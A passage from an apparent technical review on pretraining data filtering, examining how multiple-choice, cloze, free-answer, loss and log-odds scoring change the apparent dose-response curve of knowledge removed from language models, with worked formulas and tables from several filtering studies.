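The formula fitted the scores of four models well as k varied from 1 to 10. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers scores 40%, one that knows 2% scores 26.5%, and one that knows 0.2% scores 25.15%. The second tenfold loss is almost invisible on the plot. An experimenter can solve for a by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by 0.75. A proportional fall in accuracy above chance therefore equals the proportional fall in a, which is why Chen and colleagues measured their 33% fall relative to guessing. This correction makes the scale more meaningful but cannot recover differences that the test was too small to detect.

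Dividing answers into certain ones and guesses is also too crude for many filtered models. A model that can only rule out one wrong option on every four-option question will score 33% by guessing among the other three. A model that reliably answers 11% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will get the same score. These two models present different risks, and log-likelihoods on individual questions could distinguish them.

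A model that lacks the tested knowledge does not always score at chance. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models can score misleadingly well when part or all of the question is missing, and WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology, has questions that allow such shortcuts. Scores can also fall below chance when a model assigns higher probability to the wrong options because of their wording. On one set of grammar pairs about word order in questions, Sindlinger and colleagues' smallest unfiltered model scored 21.8%, where chance is 50%, and filtering lowered this to 12.6%. A model scores at chance when its preferences are unrelated to the correct answers, which may not be true of a model that relies on general word frequencies.

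### Answering by letter

The question format can itself produce a jump in accuracy. In the usual multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the model has to predict the right answer phrase and then match it to its letter. Cloze scoring doesn't require the second step, which Robinson and Wingate (2022) called symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They found that models differ greatly in how well they do it.

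Gu and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training on both formats of MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Early in training, the model scored at chance in the letter format, but its cloze score already showed some knowledge. After about 400 billion tokens, the letter score began to rise and overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The model had mainly learned how to answer in the letter format, but on a plot of the letter score alone, it would look as if the model had suddenly acquired knowledge of the subjects. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that this happened later for another model, at around one trillion tokens.

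The same difference appears between finished models. Gu and colleagues compared 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge. The eight weakest scored close to chance in the letter format but above chance under cloze scoring. Cloze scoring was less informative for strong models. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze. This is partly because some questions make sense only if the model can see all the options, such as questions where one option is "none of the above".

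Lee and colleagues found that the preferred format also depends on the task. They tested 22 newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, without examples in the prompt, and averaged the scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Letter format | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
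| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |

On HellaSwag, models that could do the task fairly well scored within ten points of chance in the letter format. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits this task because it resembles the next-token prediction the models were trained on. Including as many as ten worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps between the two formats but often did not close them. So a model's size does not guarantee that it can handle the letter format.

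To see what this could do to a dose-response curve, suppose that a model would pick the correct option on a share q of the questions, matches its choice to the right letter with probability s, and otherwise picks a letter at random. With four options, its letter score is

s·q + (1 − s)/4.

If q is 60%, raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the score from 28.5% to 56.5% with no change in knowledge. If s stays at 0.1 and filtering halves q to 30%, the score falls only from 28.5% to 25.5%. Weak letter skill can therefore hide nearly all of a filter's effect, and a difference in that skill between two models can look like a threshold in their knowledge.

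Filtering one subject should leave s roughly unchanged, since models can learn the format from other text. The risk is greatest for small models with short training runs, which are also the models researchers can most easily afford to train at many residual shares. Sindlinger and colleagues' longest run, for example, used little more than 1% of the number of tokens OLMo-7B-0424 was trained on before it began to answer by letter. A filter might also remove exam questions along with the rest of a subject, which could delay models that are close to learning the format. Letter scores on unrelated subjects would then fall too, while cloze scores on those subjects would stay about the same.

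Some evaluations run both formats and report the better score. Gu and colleagues recommend this for comparing weak and strong models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, follows that recommendation for most multiple-choice tasks. This rule can make a dose-response curve switch from one measure to another. Suppose the letter score falls from 60% to 30% between two doses while the cloze score falls from 40% to 35%. The reported score falls from 60% to 35%, a drop that neither format shows, and the curve follows the cloze score from the second dose on.

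Replacing letter accuracy with the log-probability of the correct letter gives a continuous score, but that score is still relative to the other options. A model that has learned the format puts almost all its probability on the four letters. If filtering weakens all four answers equally, the probability of the correct letter may not change, even though the log-likelihood of the answer text falls.

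## What do filtering experiments show when the same models are scored in several ways?

A scoring rule can hide a loss of knowledge or make it look sudden, so the most informative filtering experiments score the same models in more than one way. Three studies do this with models trained from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text used as a proxy for bioweapons expertise from the training data and compared two question formats. Rathi and Radford removed medical text and scored the models on multiple choice, cloze scoring, free answers and held-out loss. *DETER* mainly presents a method that trains a model against medical text, but it includes ordinary filtering as a baseline and measures loss on both medical articles and answers to medical questions.

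None of the three studies filtered text about people or AI systems. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text on how developers test and monitor AI systems and expect their results to carry over, but they experimented only with medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. The curve for biomedical knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to other subjects.

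### Two question formats that disagree

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were a final stage with more instructional and specialized text. They compared an unfiltered model with a weakly and a strongly filtered one. Both filters removed the same 8.42% of documents from the first 500 billion tokens. They differed only in the final stage, where the strong filter removed another 4.4% of the documents. That stage is one eleventh of the training, so the difference is roughly 0.4% of all the training text. The three models therefore represent little more than two levels of filtering, which may be why the two filtered models had such similar scores.

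The test itself was also flawed, because choosing the longest option answers 46% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers trained their models only until they reached 50% on this test. A model that had lost all the relevant biology knowledge but still chose the longest option could therefore score only about four points below one that had lost none, and the dose-response curve would look almost flat.

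To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Because the shortcuts fail on the remaining questions, a model that relies on them could score below the 25% expected from random guessing. They also prepared 1,076 questions for cloze scoring, leaving out those that make sense only if the model can see all the options.

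On the cloze questions, the filtered models scored at chance, as if they knew none of the tested biology. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered the score, but not as far as circuit breaking, a technique that developers apply after training to disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did slightly better than circuit breaking on the cloze questions, so which method seems to remove more knowledge depends on the question format.

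One likely reason is that a model can compare the options and use general biology to rule some out, even if it could not have produced the answer. But the two formats also used different sets of questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Using both formats to score only the questions that the two sets share would separate these explanations.

Two other results suggest that the multiple-choice score depends on more than biological knowledge. In the first, O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested them on other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but not under cloze scoring. The 32 questions seem unlikely to have supplied the missing biology, and the researchers speculate that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

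In the second, they had another language model rewrite 24,453 existing documents on this kind of biology to contain false information, then added the altered versions to the final training stage. They expected the false documents to suppress the knowledge further, but scores on the biology tests often rose. They again attribute this to the models becoming familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts. Some true facts might also have survived the rewriting, although one version altered the text radically. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has learned the facts behind the correct answers.

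For the cloze questions too, the study's main comparison reports only accuracy. Once accuracy falls to chance, it cannot show whether the correct answers became slightly or vastly less likely. The researchers released their models, so others can calculate the answer log-likelihoods without repeating the training.

### One removed subject, four kinds of score

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. They compared an unfiltered series with three filtered ones. Document filtering drops whole documents. Token masking leaves medical words in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder.

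These methods leave different doses of medical text because medical words are scattered widely. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical, yet only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Document filtering therefore leaves many short medical passages in documents on other subjects, and the token filters catch more of them. The researchers did not calculate the share of medical text that remained, but the unfiltered, document-filtered and token-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models can be treated as three rough doses on a curve.

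Before testing these models on multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained them further on about 122,000 examples to teach them the format. On similar questions held back from this training, accuracy rose from 23%, about chance, to 66%. Without this step, even the unfiltered model might have scored at chance on medicine. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on science, humanities and other non-medical questions, with a slight drop in biology under token filtering. The filtered models had therefore learned the format, so their low medical scores must have another cause.

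| Score on medicine, 1.8-billion-parameter models | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, two medical exams | Near chance | Near chance, and lower on one exam |
| Cloze scoring | Around chance | Around chance |
| Correct free answers | Moderate fall | 10 to 20 times fewer |
| Medical loss, as a compute slowdown | About 30-fold | Over 7,000-fold with token removal |

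Multiple-choice scores differ only slightly between the two kinds of filtering. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on US medical licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU, but someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that document filtering had already removed nearly all the medical knowledge.

The free answers suggest otherwise. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model also described contaminated food but named the wrong microbes, including *Salmonella*. The token-masked model gave bullying and social media as causes, and the model trained with token removal described botulism as a product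 of cell division. All three filtered models were wrong, but the document-filtered model's answer clearly showed more knowledge of botulism than the other two.

The paper reports a tenfold fall in correct answers under token filtering in one place and a fall of up to twentyfold in another. These figures may overstate how much medical knowledge the models lost, because the judge marked each reply as simply correct or incorrect, and a reply can contain several claims. Suppose a reply makes six claims and all of them must be true. If filtering lowers the chance that each claim is true from 90% to 60%, the share of fully correct replies falls from 53% to 5%, which is more than tenfold. Scoring free answers this way can therefore exaggerate a decline, as exact match does for long answers. The score was lenient in another respect, because the judge could accept a true reply that did not answer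 the question.

Linear probes also show that a coarse test can miss a loss that a finer test reveals. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so the model does not have to answer questions. Rathi and Radford used probes to test which distinctions the models could represent. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones at telling medical from non-medical tokens, and the gap closed as the models grew. But token-filtered models with 61 million parameters were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suggest that the first task only requires a model to separate words it trained on from words it did not.

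### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford converted losses into compute to make them comparable across model sizes. They estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as a filtered one. If the unfiltered model needs only one thirtieth as much compute as the filtered model, filtering has caused a 30-fold slowdown.

The conversion uses the power law that links loss to compute. If the loss of the unfiltered models falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −κ, then

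slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/κ),

where both losses come from models trained with the same compute. Because κ is usually small, the exponent is large, and a moderate rise in loss becomes an enormous slowdown. Suppose that κ is 0.05. A loss that is 10% higher gives a slowdown of about 7, a loss 20% higher gives 38, and a loss 56% higher gives about 7,000. So the figure of 7,000 does not by itself mean that the model's knowledge collapsed. A plot of slowdown against dose could even show an apparent threshold of its own, although it comes from a continuous score, unless the slowdown is on a logarithmic scale.

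In the formula, the logarithm of the slowdown is proportional to the logarithm of the loss ratio, whatever the value of κ. Document filtering therefore accounts for ln 30 / ln 7,000, or less than two fifths, of the total rise in the logarithm of the loss. The rest comes between document filtering and token removal, where the exam scores were already near chance. This is the best evidence in the study that a multiple-choice score can level off while the models continue to get worse.

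Part of that later rise may come from how token filtering works. A model that was never trained to predict a word such as "thrombus" will give it a low probability even where the context makes it obvious. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a somewhat privileged measure for token masking, because masking directly changes how the model learns to predict those words, so they added question-based tests. The free answers show the same trend as the loss, so missing vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation.

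The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore gives the 1.8-billion-parameter model the medical loss of an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range of sizes that the researchers trained. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters, but the smallest models in their main series had 61 million, so the estimate probably depends on extending the power law below the measured range. We can be more confident that the slowdown was very large than that it was close to 7,000.

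### Loss on models too small for an exam

Rathi and Radford tested only their largest models on exam questions. In early experiments, smaller unfiltered models did so poorly that the researchers could not tell whether filtering had any effect.

*DETER* avoids this problem by using answer log-likelihood, chosen because it gives a more informative signal for small models, whose accuracy can remain near chance. It gives each model a medical question without any options and measures the average loss per token on the correct answer. To reduce random variation, it averages the results over four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the last tenth of training. The medical score gives equal weight to three medical benchmarks and the medical part of MMLU.

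Its document filter removed 20% of the training tokens. On a labelled test set, the filter flagged 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical. The table gives the change in loss per answer token, in nats, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Other subjects, document filter |
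|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

Filtering clearly raised medical loss at every model size, including sizes at which an exam might have shown no effect. The effect was specific to medicine, the removed domain, since loss rose much less in biology and hardly changed in other subjects. Under document filtering, medical loss rose by 1.24 to 1.39 nats, with no clear trend across model sizes. Under token filtering, it rose more in larger models, but the increase from the second-largest model to the largest is hard to interpret because the researchers also removed a larger share of tokens for the largest model (20% instead of 15%).

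The lack of a trend for document filtering seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that both kinds of filtering become more effective in larger models. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Suppose again that κ is 0.05 and that filtering always adds 0.2 nats to the loss. For a small model whose loss rises from 4.0 to 4.2, this is a 2.7-fold slowdown. For a larger model whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2, it is a 3.6-fold slowdown, because the same addition is larger relative to the lower loss. The slowdown can therefore grow while the gap in nats stays the same. (The two studies also used different classifiers and optimizers, either of which could matter.)

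The choice of text matters as much as the choice of scale. On held-out medical research articles, document filtering in *DETER* raised the loss by 0.23 nats per token at 521 million parameters and 0.21 at 1,030 million, compared with 1.37 and 1.27 on the answers to questions. Ordinary words dilute the effect in an article, as in the Mars example. An article also introduces many of the terms it uses later, which helps the model predict them, while a question gives the model much less help.

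These differences become larger when converted into probabilities. At 521 million parameters, filtering divided the typical probability of a token in an article by about 1.3 and that of an answer token by about 4. If each token in a five-token answer becomes four times less likely, the whole answer becomes roughly 1,000 times less likely, and exact match on sampled answers would fall by the same factor. The same filter could therefore appear to do slight damage to the same model when scored on article tokens, moderate damage when scored on answer tokens, and total damage when scored by exact match.

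A small average rise in loss on running text is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge of a subject. The log-likelihood of answers is a better measure of what a model can still answer than loss on whole articles.

### Experiments with more than two doses

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one shows how much knowledge the filter removed, but not how knowledge changes at levels of filtering in between. A single figure, such as the 33% fall that Chen and colleagues reported, has the same limitation. To look for a threshold, an experimenter needs to test intermediate levels.

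Rathi and Radford ran three relevant experiments, all with models of at most 521 million parameters. In the first, they varied the classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Token filtering kept its advantage over document filtering throughout this range, and they do not report a sudden jump in medical loss.

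This is some evidence for a gradual decline, but the sweep was not designed to find a threshold. The researchers plotted medical loss against biology loss rather than against the amount of medical text left. On that plot, a sudden change would appear only as a wide gap between neighbouring points, and widely spaced settings could produce the same gap. The share of tokens removed is also a poor measure of the amount of medical text left, especially for the strictest filters, which remove a great deal of other training data. In a related set of runs, stricter filters improved the balance between lost medical knowledge and retained knowledge in sufficiently large models, but reduced performance on everything.

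The second experiment is closer to a dose-response curve. Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier, which was right about 89% of the time, and flipped each one with probability r. With accuracy a, the new error rate is

error = (1 − a)(1 − r) + a·r.

Flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels raises the error from 11% to about 15%, 19% and 27%. If the classifier is equally accurate on medical and other tokens, this error rate is also the share of medical tokens that escape the filter, so it equals the residual share f. (The flips also remove harmless tokens at random, which a pure change of dose would not do.)

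The slowdown fell as a power law as the error rate rose, so additional errors did the most harm when the filter was accurate. On ordinary axes this looks like a collapse near the lowest error rates, but on logarithmic axes it is a straight line with no threshold. For a developer, improving a good filter therefore helps more than making the same improvement to a bad one. The lowest error rate tested was 11%, however, so the experiment cannot show whether there is a real threshold when only 1% or 0.1% of the medical text is left.

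In the third experiment, the researchers varied when filtering began. Starting it after 40% of training made it about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown, and they describe filtering only towards the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout. A late start exposes the model to more medical text, but it also changes the order of the data, so the model can forget some of that text during the rest of training. A model that saw the same amount of medical text spread evenly might do better on medicine, so these results do not translate directly into residual share.

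Rathi and Radford used only loss or the slowdown in these three experiments, because models of this size were too weak for exam questions. They used several kinds of score only on the largest models, and they trained one version of those per filtering method, so no experiment in the study has both many doses and many scores. *DETER* also tests four token-filtering rates, from 9.2% to 50%, at 113 million parameters, but compares them by how much retraining an attacker would need to recover the removed knowledge.

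| Experiment | Doses | Scores | Visible shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 3, of which 2 are nearly equal | Multiple choice, cloze | One drop, to chance on cloze only |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | 3 rough doses | Multiple choice, cloze, free answers, loss | Exam scores near chance after the first cut; loss and free answers worsen further |
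| Rathi and Radford, classifier threshold | Several, 3% to 50% of tokens removed | Loss | Gradual, with no jump reported |
| Rathi and Radford, label errors | Several, from 11% error upwards | Slowdown | Power law |
| Rathi and Radford, delayed filtering | Several starting points | Slowdown | Steep loss of effectiveness with delay |
| *DETER*, document filter | 2 at each of 4 model sizes | Loss on answers and articles | Not visible from 2 doses |
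| Sindlinger and colleagues, factual knowledge | 2 for each corpus | Ranking accuracy | Not visible from 2 doses |

None of these experiments both tests enough doses to locate a threshold and reports enough scores to show whether the threshold is real. In *DETER*, the residual share of medical documents is either 1 or about 0.01, and a collapse anywhere between those values would produce the same two results. The threshold sweep by Rathi and Radford comes closest, but it would need a residual share for each setting and a right-or-wrong score alongside the loss. The chess experiments by Marosi and Antal vary f directly, so they are better suited to tracing the curve, but they test a skill rather than medical facts.

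## What shape does the curve take on a continuous scale?

Marosi and Antal traced the curve for one chess skill on a score with no floor. They trained models at residual shares from 1 down to 0.01, and others at 0, and recorded how probable the correct behaviour was instead of whether it occurred. They then tried other skills, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. (They also measured how quickly models pick up a withheld skill once its data return, which is a separate question from the shape of the curve.)

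### Removing targets instead of text

In their main method, target thinning, the researchers kept only a fraction f of a skill's training targets but left all the text for the model to read. The remaining share of targets is therefore known exactly, which is rare when experimenters filter documents.

In chess, the text is a record of games with one move per token. The thinned targets are the moves of a player whose king is in check, which make up about 7% of all moves. The player must end the threat to the king, so many otherwise legal moves are forbidden. Marosi and Antal define competence as the total probability a model gives to legal replies, divided by the total it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack. Competence doesn't score moves as right or wrong, and its log odds have no upper or lower limit.

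The same design works for other skills. In the board game Othello, a player with no legal move must pass. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. In strings of nested brackets, each closing bracket must match its opening bracket. In web text, the researchers thinned targets such as the names of capital cities and verbs that agree with their subject. In every domain, they compared models at the same background loss, which is the prediction error outside the thinned targets.

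In one control, Marosi and Antal kept all of the check targets but gave each a tenth of its normal weight in training, instead of keeping 10% of them at full weight. The log odds of the two sets of models differed by only 0.009 on average. If a model had to see some minimum number of different examples to learn the skill, the models that saw all of them might have done better. At this dose, only the total weight of the training signal seemed to matter.

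### Why the odds should follow a straight line

Marosi and Antal derive a formula for the curve by treating a prediction as a weighted tally. For a given chess position, the tally covers the moves that followed similar positions in training. Some of these moves come from the skill's own targets, which have weight f, and the rest come from the remainder of the corpus, whose weight stays the same.

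Players in check have to make legal replies, so the skill's own targets add only to the legal side of the tally. The moves that leave the king under attack come from the rest of the corpus, where they were legal because there was no check. Lowering f therefore shrinks the legal side and leaves the other side alone. The odds of a legal reply are the ratio of the two sides, so they change in a straight line between the odds of an unexposed model (f = 0) and those of a model with all the targets (f = 1):

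odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Dividing by odds(1), and writing the ratio odds(0)/odds(1) as τ/(1 + τ), gives

odds(f)/odds(1) = f + (1 − f) · τ/(1 + τ) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ).

The logarithm of this ratio is the change in log odds:

change in log odds = ln[(f + τ)/(1 + τ)].

The corpus support, τ, measures how much the rest of the training text contributes to the skill, relative to what the skill's own targets contribute. If τ is 0.015, the rest of the corpus contributes about as much as 1.5% of the skill's targets. An experimenter can calculate τ from the two models at the ends of the curve, then use the formula to make predictions for every residual share in between without any fitting.

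The derivation assumes, among other things, that at a given background loss, a model's internal representation of a position does not depend on f. A real threshold could violate this assumption, for instance if a model formed a usable concept of check only after enough training on replies to check. The formula is smooth because it assumes that nothing like this happens, so it is evidence for a gradual decline only if the measured scores follow it.

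### How well the formula fits

In chess they follow it closely. The table gives the average change in log odds relative to models with all the targets, for models with 9.7 million and 64 million parameters.

| Residual share f | 9.7 million, measured | 9.7 million, formula | 64 million, measured | 64 million, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.37 | – | – |
| 0.3 | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
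| 0.2 | −0.81 | −0.78 | – | – |
| 0.1 | −1.07 | −1.03 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| 0.05 | −1.28 | −1.22 | – | – |
| 0.03 | – | – | −1.88 | −1.75 |
| 0.01 | – | – | −2.12 | −2.02 |

The typical (root mean square) error was 0.039 logits, the unit of log odds, across 15 of the smaller models and 0.089 across four of the larger ones. An error of 0.039 logits is the difference between 90% and 89.6% competence. For the larger models, the dose was cut from f = 1 in four steps, each to about a third of the previous dose, and the log odds fell by 0.73, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.24. A collapse would have made one of these drops much larger than its neighbours.

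A more demanding test is to predict low doses from high ones. Marosi and Antal fitted a version of the formula only to chess models with residual shares of at least 0.1 and used it to predict the skill of those with smaller shares. In this and similar tests on held-out model sizes and training schedules, median errors ranged from 0.026 to 0.040 logits. If the skill had collapsed below 0.1, a curve fitted only to larger shares would not have predicted the collapse.

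The changes in the table are smaller than the formula gives for a single position. With τ at 0.02 and f at 0.1, the formula gives a change in log odds of −2.14, but the larger models lost 1.32. The difference arises because competence averages the probabilities from thousands of positions, some easy and some hard. Suppose a model has a competence of 0.99 on half the positions and 0.50 on the rest, and filtering divides the odds by nine everywhere. The two values fall to 0.92 and 0.10, which lowers their average from 0.745 to 0.508. The log odds of the average fall by 1.04, although the log odds of each position fall by 2.20. In chess, the pooled log odds changed 0.55 to 0.67 times as much as those of single positions, and the formula's predictions in the table allow for this. Even a continuous score can therefore understate a loss if the experimenter averages before taking the log odds.

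In the derivation, each position has its own corpus support, but using individual values raised the error to 0.20 logits for the smaller models and 0.32 for the larger ones. Estimates for single positions may be noisy, or the tally may describe the average position better than any particular one.

Outside chess, the formula is much less accurate unless the researchers fit it to the data. To fit it, they multiply the logarithm by a sensitivity κ and choose κ and τ separately at each background loss. The next table gives the typical error for six skills in models with 9.7 million parameters.

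| Skill | Error without fitting (logits) | Error with fitting (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching nearby brackets | 1.71 | 0.39 |
| Closing rings in molecules | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Passing in Othello | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Closing branches in molecules | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Finding the only legal move in Othello | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Subject–verb agreement in web text | 0.26 | 0.10 |

An error of 1.7 logits is the difference between 90% and 62% competence. In the bracket task, the models lost far more of the skill than the formula predicted. The fitted curves are also smooth, so the prediction errors seem to be more about how far the skill declines than about the shape of the decline. But a formula with two free parameters can fit many shapes, and errors of 0.3 or 0.4 logits could hide a modest jump. The evidence for a gradual decline is strong for replies to check and weaker for the other skills. It also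 conflicts with the jump in validation loss that Berti and colleagues describe for synthetic biographies.

The largest test involves knowledge closer to what developers filter. For each of two random seeds, Marosi and Antal trained three 7-billion-parameter models on web text: one with all the targets that state a country's capital, one with none and one with 30%. They measured the probability of the correct answer on 816 prompts. The unfitted formula's prediction differed from the measured change by 0.14 logits, less than half the 0.31-logit difference between the two seeds. Leaving out corpus support would have raised the error to 0.61 logits.

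This is good evidence that the formula gives roughly the right depth at f = 0.3. It doesn't establish the shape of the curve, because 0.3 is the only residual share tested between the two ends, and the value of τ comes from the ends. The same three models would also be consistent with a collapse at f = 0.05.

### What the rest of the corpus contributes

A subject's corpus support changes during training. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training, at a background loss of 2.8 nats, to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. At the same background loss, τ showed no trend with model size. It falls because models trained on the skill's targets keep improving at the skill, while models not trained on them improve much more slowly.

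The gap between filtered and unfiltered models therefore widens as both improve on the rest of the corpus. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the gap grew by 1.39 logits for unexposed models but by only 0.22 for models trained on 30% of the targets. Marosi and Antal use this to explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective in larger models, which learn the rest of the corpus better.

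But if a filter lets some text through, the change in log odds approaches ln f as τ approaches zero, so at f = 0.1 filtering can never cut the odds by more than a factor of ten. With τ at 0.015, if the unfiltered model's competence rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the filtered model's rises from about 0.50 to 0.92. A developer who looked only at the widening gap might not notice that the filtered model had become good at the skill.

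Some of the corpus support for replies to check comes from neighbouring material. Even when there is no check, a player may not make a move that exposes the king to attack. When Marosi and Antal also dropped the targets for positions where this rule matters, the support fell by 63%. Dropping random sets of positions lowered it by 33% or 19%, close to the share of positions dropped. A filter that removes neighbouring subjects can thus weaken a skill more than the skill's own residual share would suggest, but it also weakens knowledge that the developer may want to keep.

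Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) had studied the same kind of support in grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. They removed all sentences with a certain construction from the training text and tested whether models could still handle it from indirect evidence. The amount of indirect evidence varies widely. A small SMILES model trained without the relevant targets gave the digit that closes a ring a probability of 0.0004, so it had learned almost nothing about closing rings from the rest of the molecule strings.

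### One smooth curve, two different scores

We can use the formula to check what a right-or-wrong score does to a curve that is smooth by construction. Suppose an unfiltered model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The table applies the formula to the late and early values of corpus support in chess. Both cases use the same unfiltered probability to keep the comparison simple, although a real model would normally be less certain early in training.

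| Residual share f | Probability, τ = 0.015 | Log odds, τ = 0.015 | Probability, τ = 0.15 | Log odds, τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 90.0% | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 73.6% | 1.03 | 77.9% | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 0.02 | 66.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 28.5% | −0.92 | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 18.1% | −1.51 | 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 0 | 11.7% | −2.02 | 54.0% | 0.16 |

When a question has two possible answers, the cut-off for a right-or-wrong score is 50%. With τ at 0.015, the answer flips at f = 0.098. If every question on the test resembled this one, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% as f dropped below that point, and an experimenter might report that models need about a tenth of the relevant text to learn the subject. But the log odds change by less than 0.02 between f = 0.1 and f = 0.098, while the cuts on either side of that point each lower them by about one logit.

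With τ at 0.15, accuracy stays at 100% even when the filter removes all of the text. The filter seems to have done nothing, although it cut the odds of a correct answer from 9 to about 1.2. If the unfiltered probability of a correct answer is 90%, the answer stays correct after complete filtering whenever τ is above 0.125. A small difference in corpus support can therefore determine whether a test shows accuracy falling to zero or no effect.

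Accuracy on a test with varied questions would decline in stages, as it did under greedy exact match. With τ at 0.015, questions with unfiltered probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95% flip at residual shares of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.04, respectively. A question that starts at 99% never flips.

### Linear and logarithmic doses

As in the Mars example, the shape also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, with τ at 0.015, removing the first tenth of the text (from f = 1 to 0.9) lowers the log odds by 0.10. Removing the last tenth (from 0.1 to 0) lowers them by 2.04, almost half of the total decline of 4.21. The curve is therefore nearly level for most of the plot and drops steeply near f = 0. The same formula applies along the whole curve, but the log odds depend on proportional changes in f + τ, which are larger when f is small.

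On a logarithmic axis, the same curve slopes down and then flattens. Successive tenfold cuts in the residual share, starting from f = 1, lower the log odds by 2.18, 1.53, 0.45 and 0.06. The slope of the curve against ln f is

f/(f + τ),

which is close to 1 when f is much larger than τ, exactly one half when f = τ, and close to 0 when f is much smaller. (The pooled scores have the same slope multiplied by κ.) Making τ ten times as large moves the bend ten times as far from zero, so with τ at 0.15 the first three cuts cost 1.53, 0.45 and 0.06.

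Once the residual share f is down to τ, where the curve bends, removing all the remaining text can at most halve the odds, because f + τ falls from 2τ to τ. To weaken the skill further, a developer would have to reduce the corpus support by filtering related subjects. A bend at f = 0.015 is practically invisible on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis cannot show f = 0. Marosi and Antal plotted their unexposed models to the left of a break in the axis, where a reader can see the level at which the curve should flatten.

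The steep drop near zero also appears in an independent experiment. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the researchers trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the domain to remove, and varied the percentage of Spanish text that the filter missed. Loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. The formula predicts this, because English stories teach a model little Spanish and corpus support should therefore be close to zero. But a real threshold at a very low dose would also fit this description, and only a plot on a logarithmic axis, with several points near zero, could tell the two explanations apart.

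Research on how often models see facts also supports a logarithmic scale. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared facts of different frequency within OLMo, an openly documented model. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency (a correlation of 0.93). In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the topic's coverage in the training data. The usual S-shaped curve, the logistic, is a straight line in log odds, so this result matches the sloping part of the formula.

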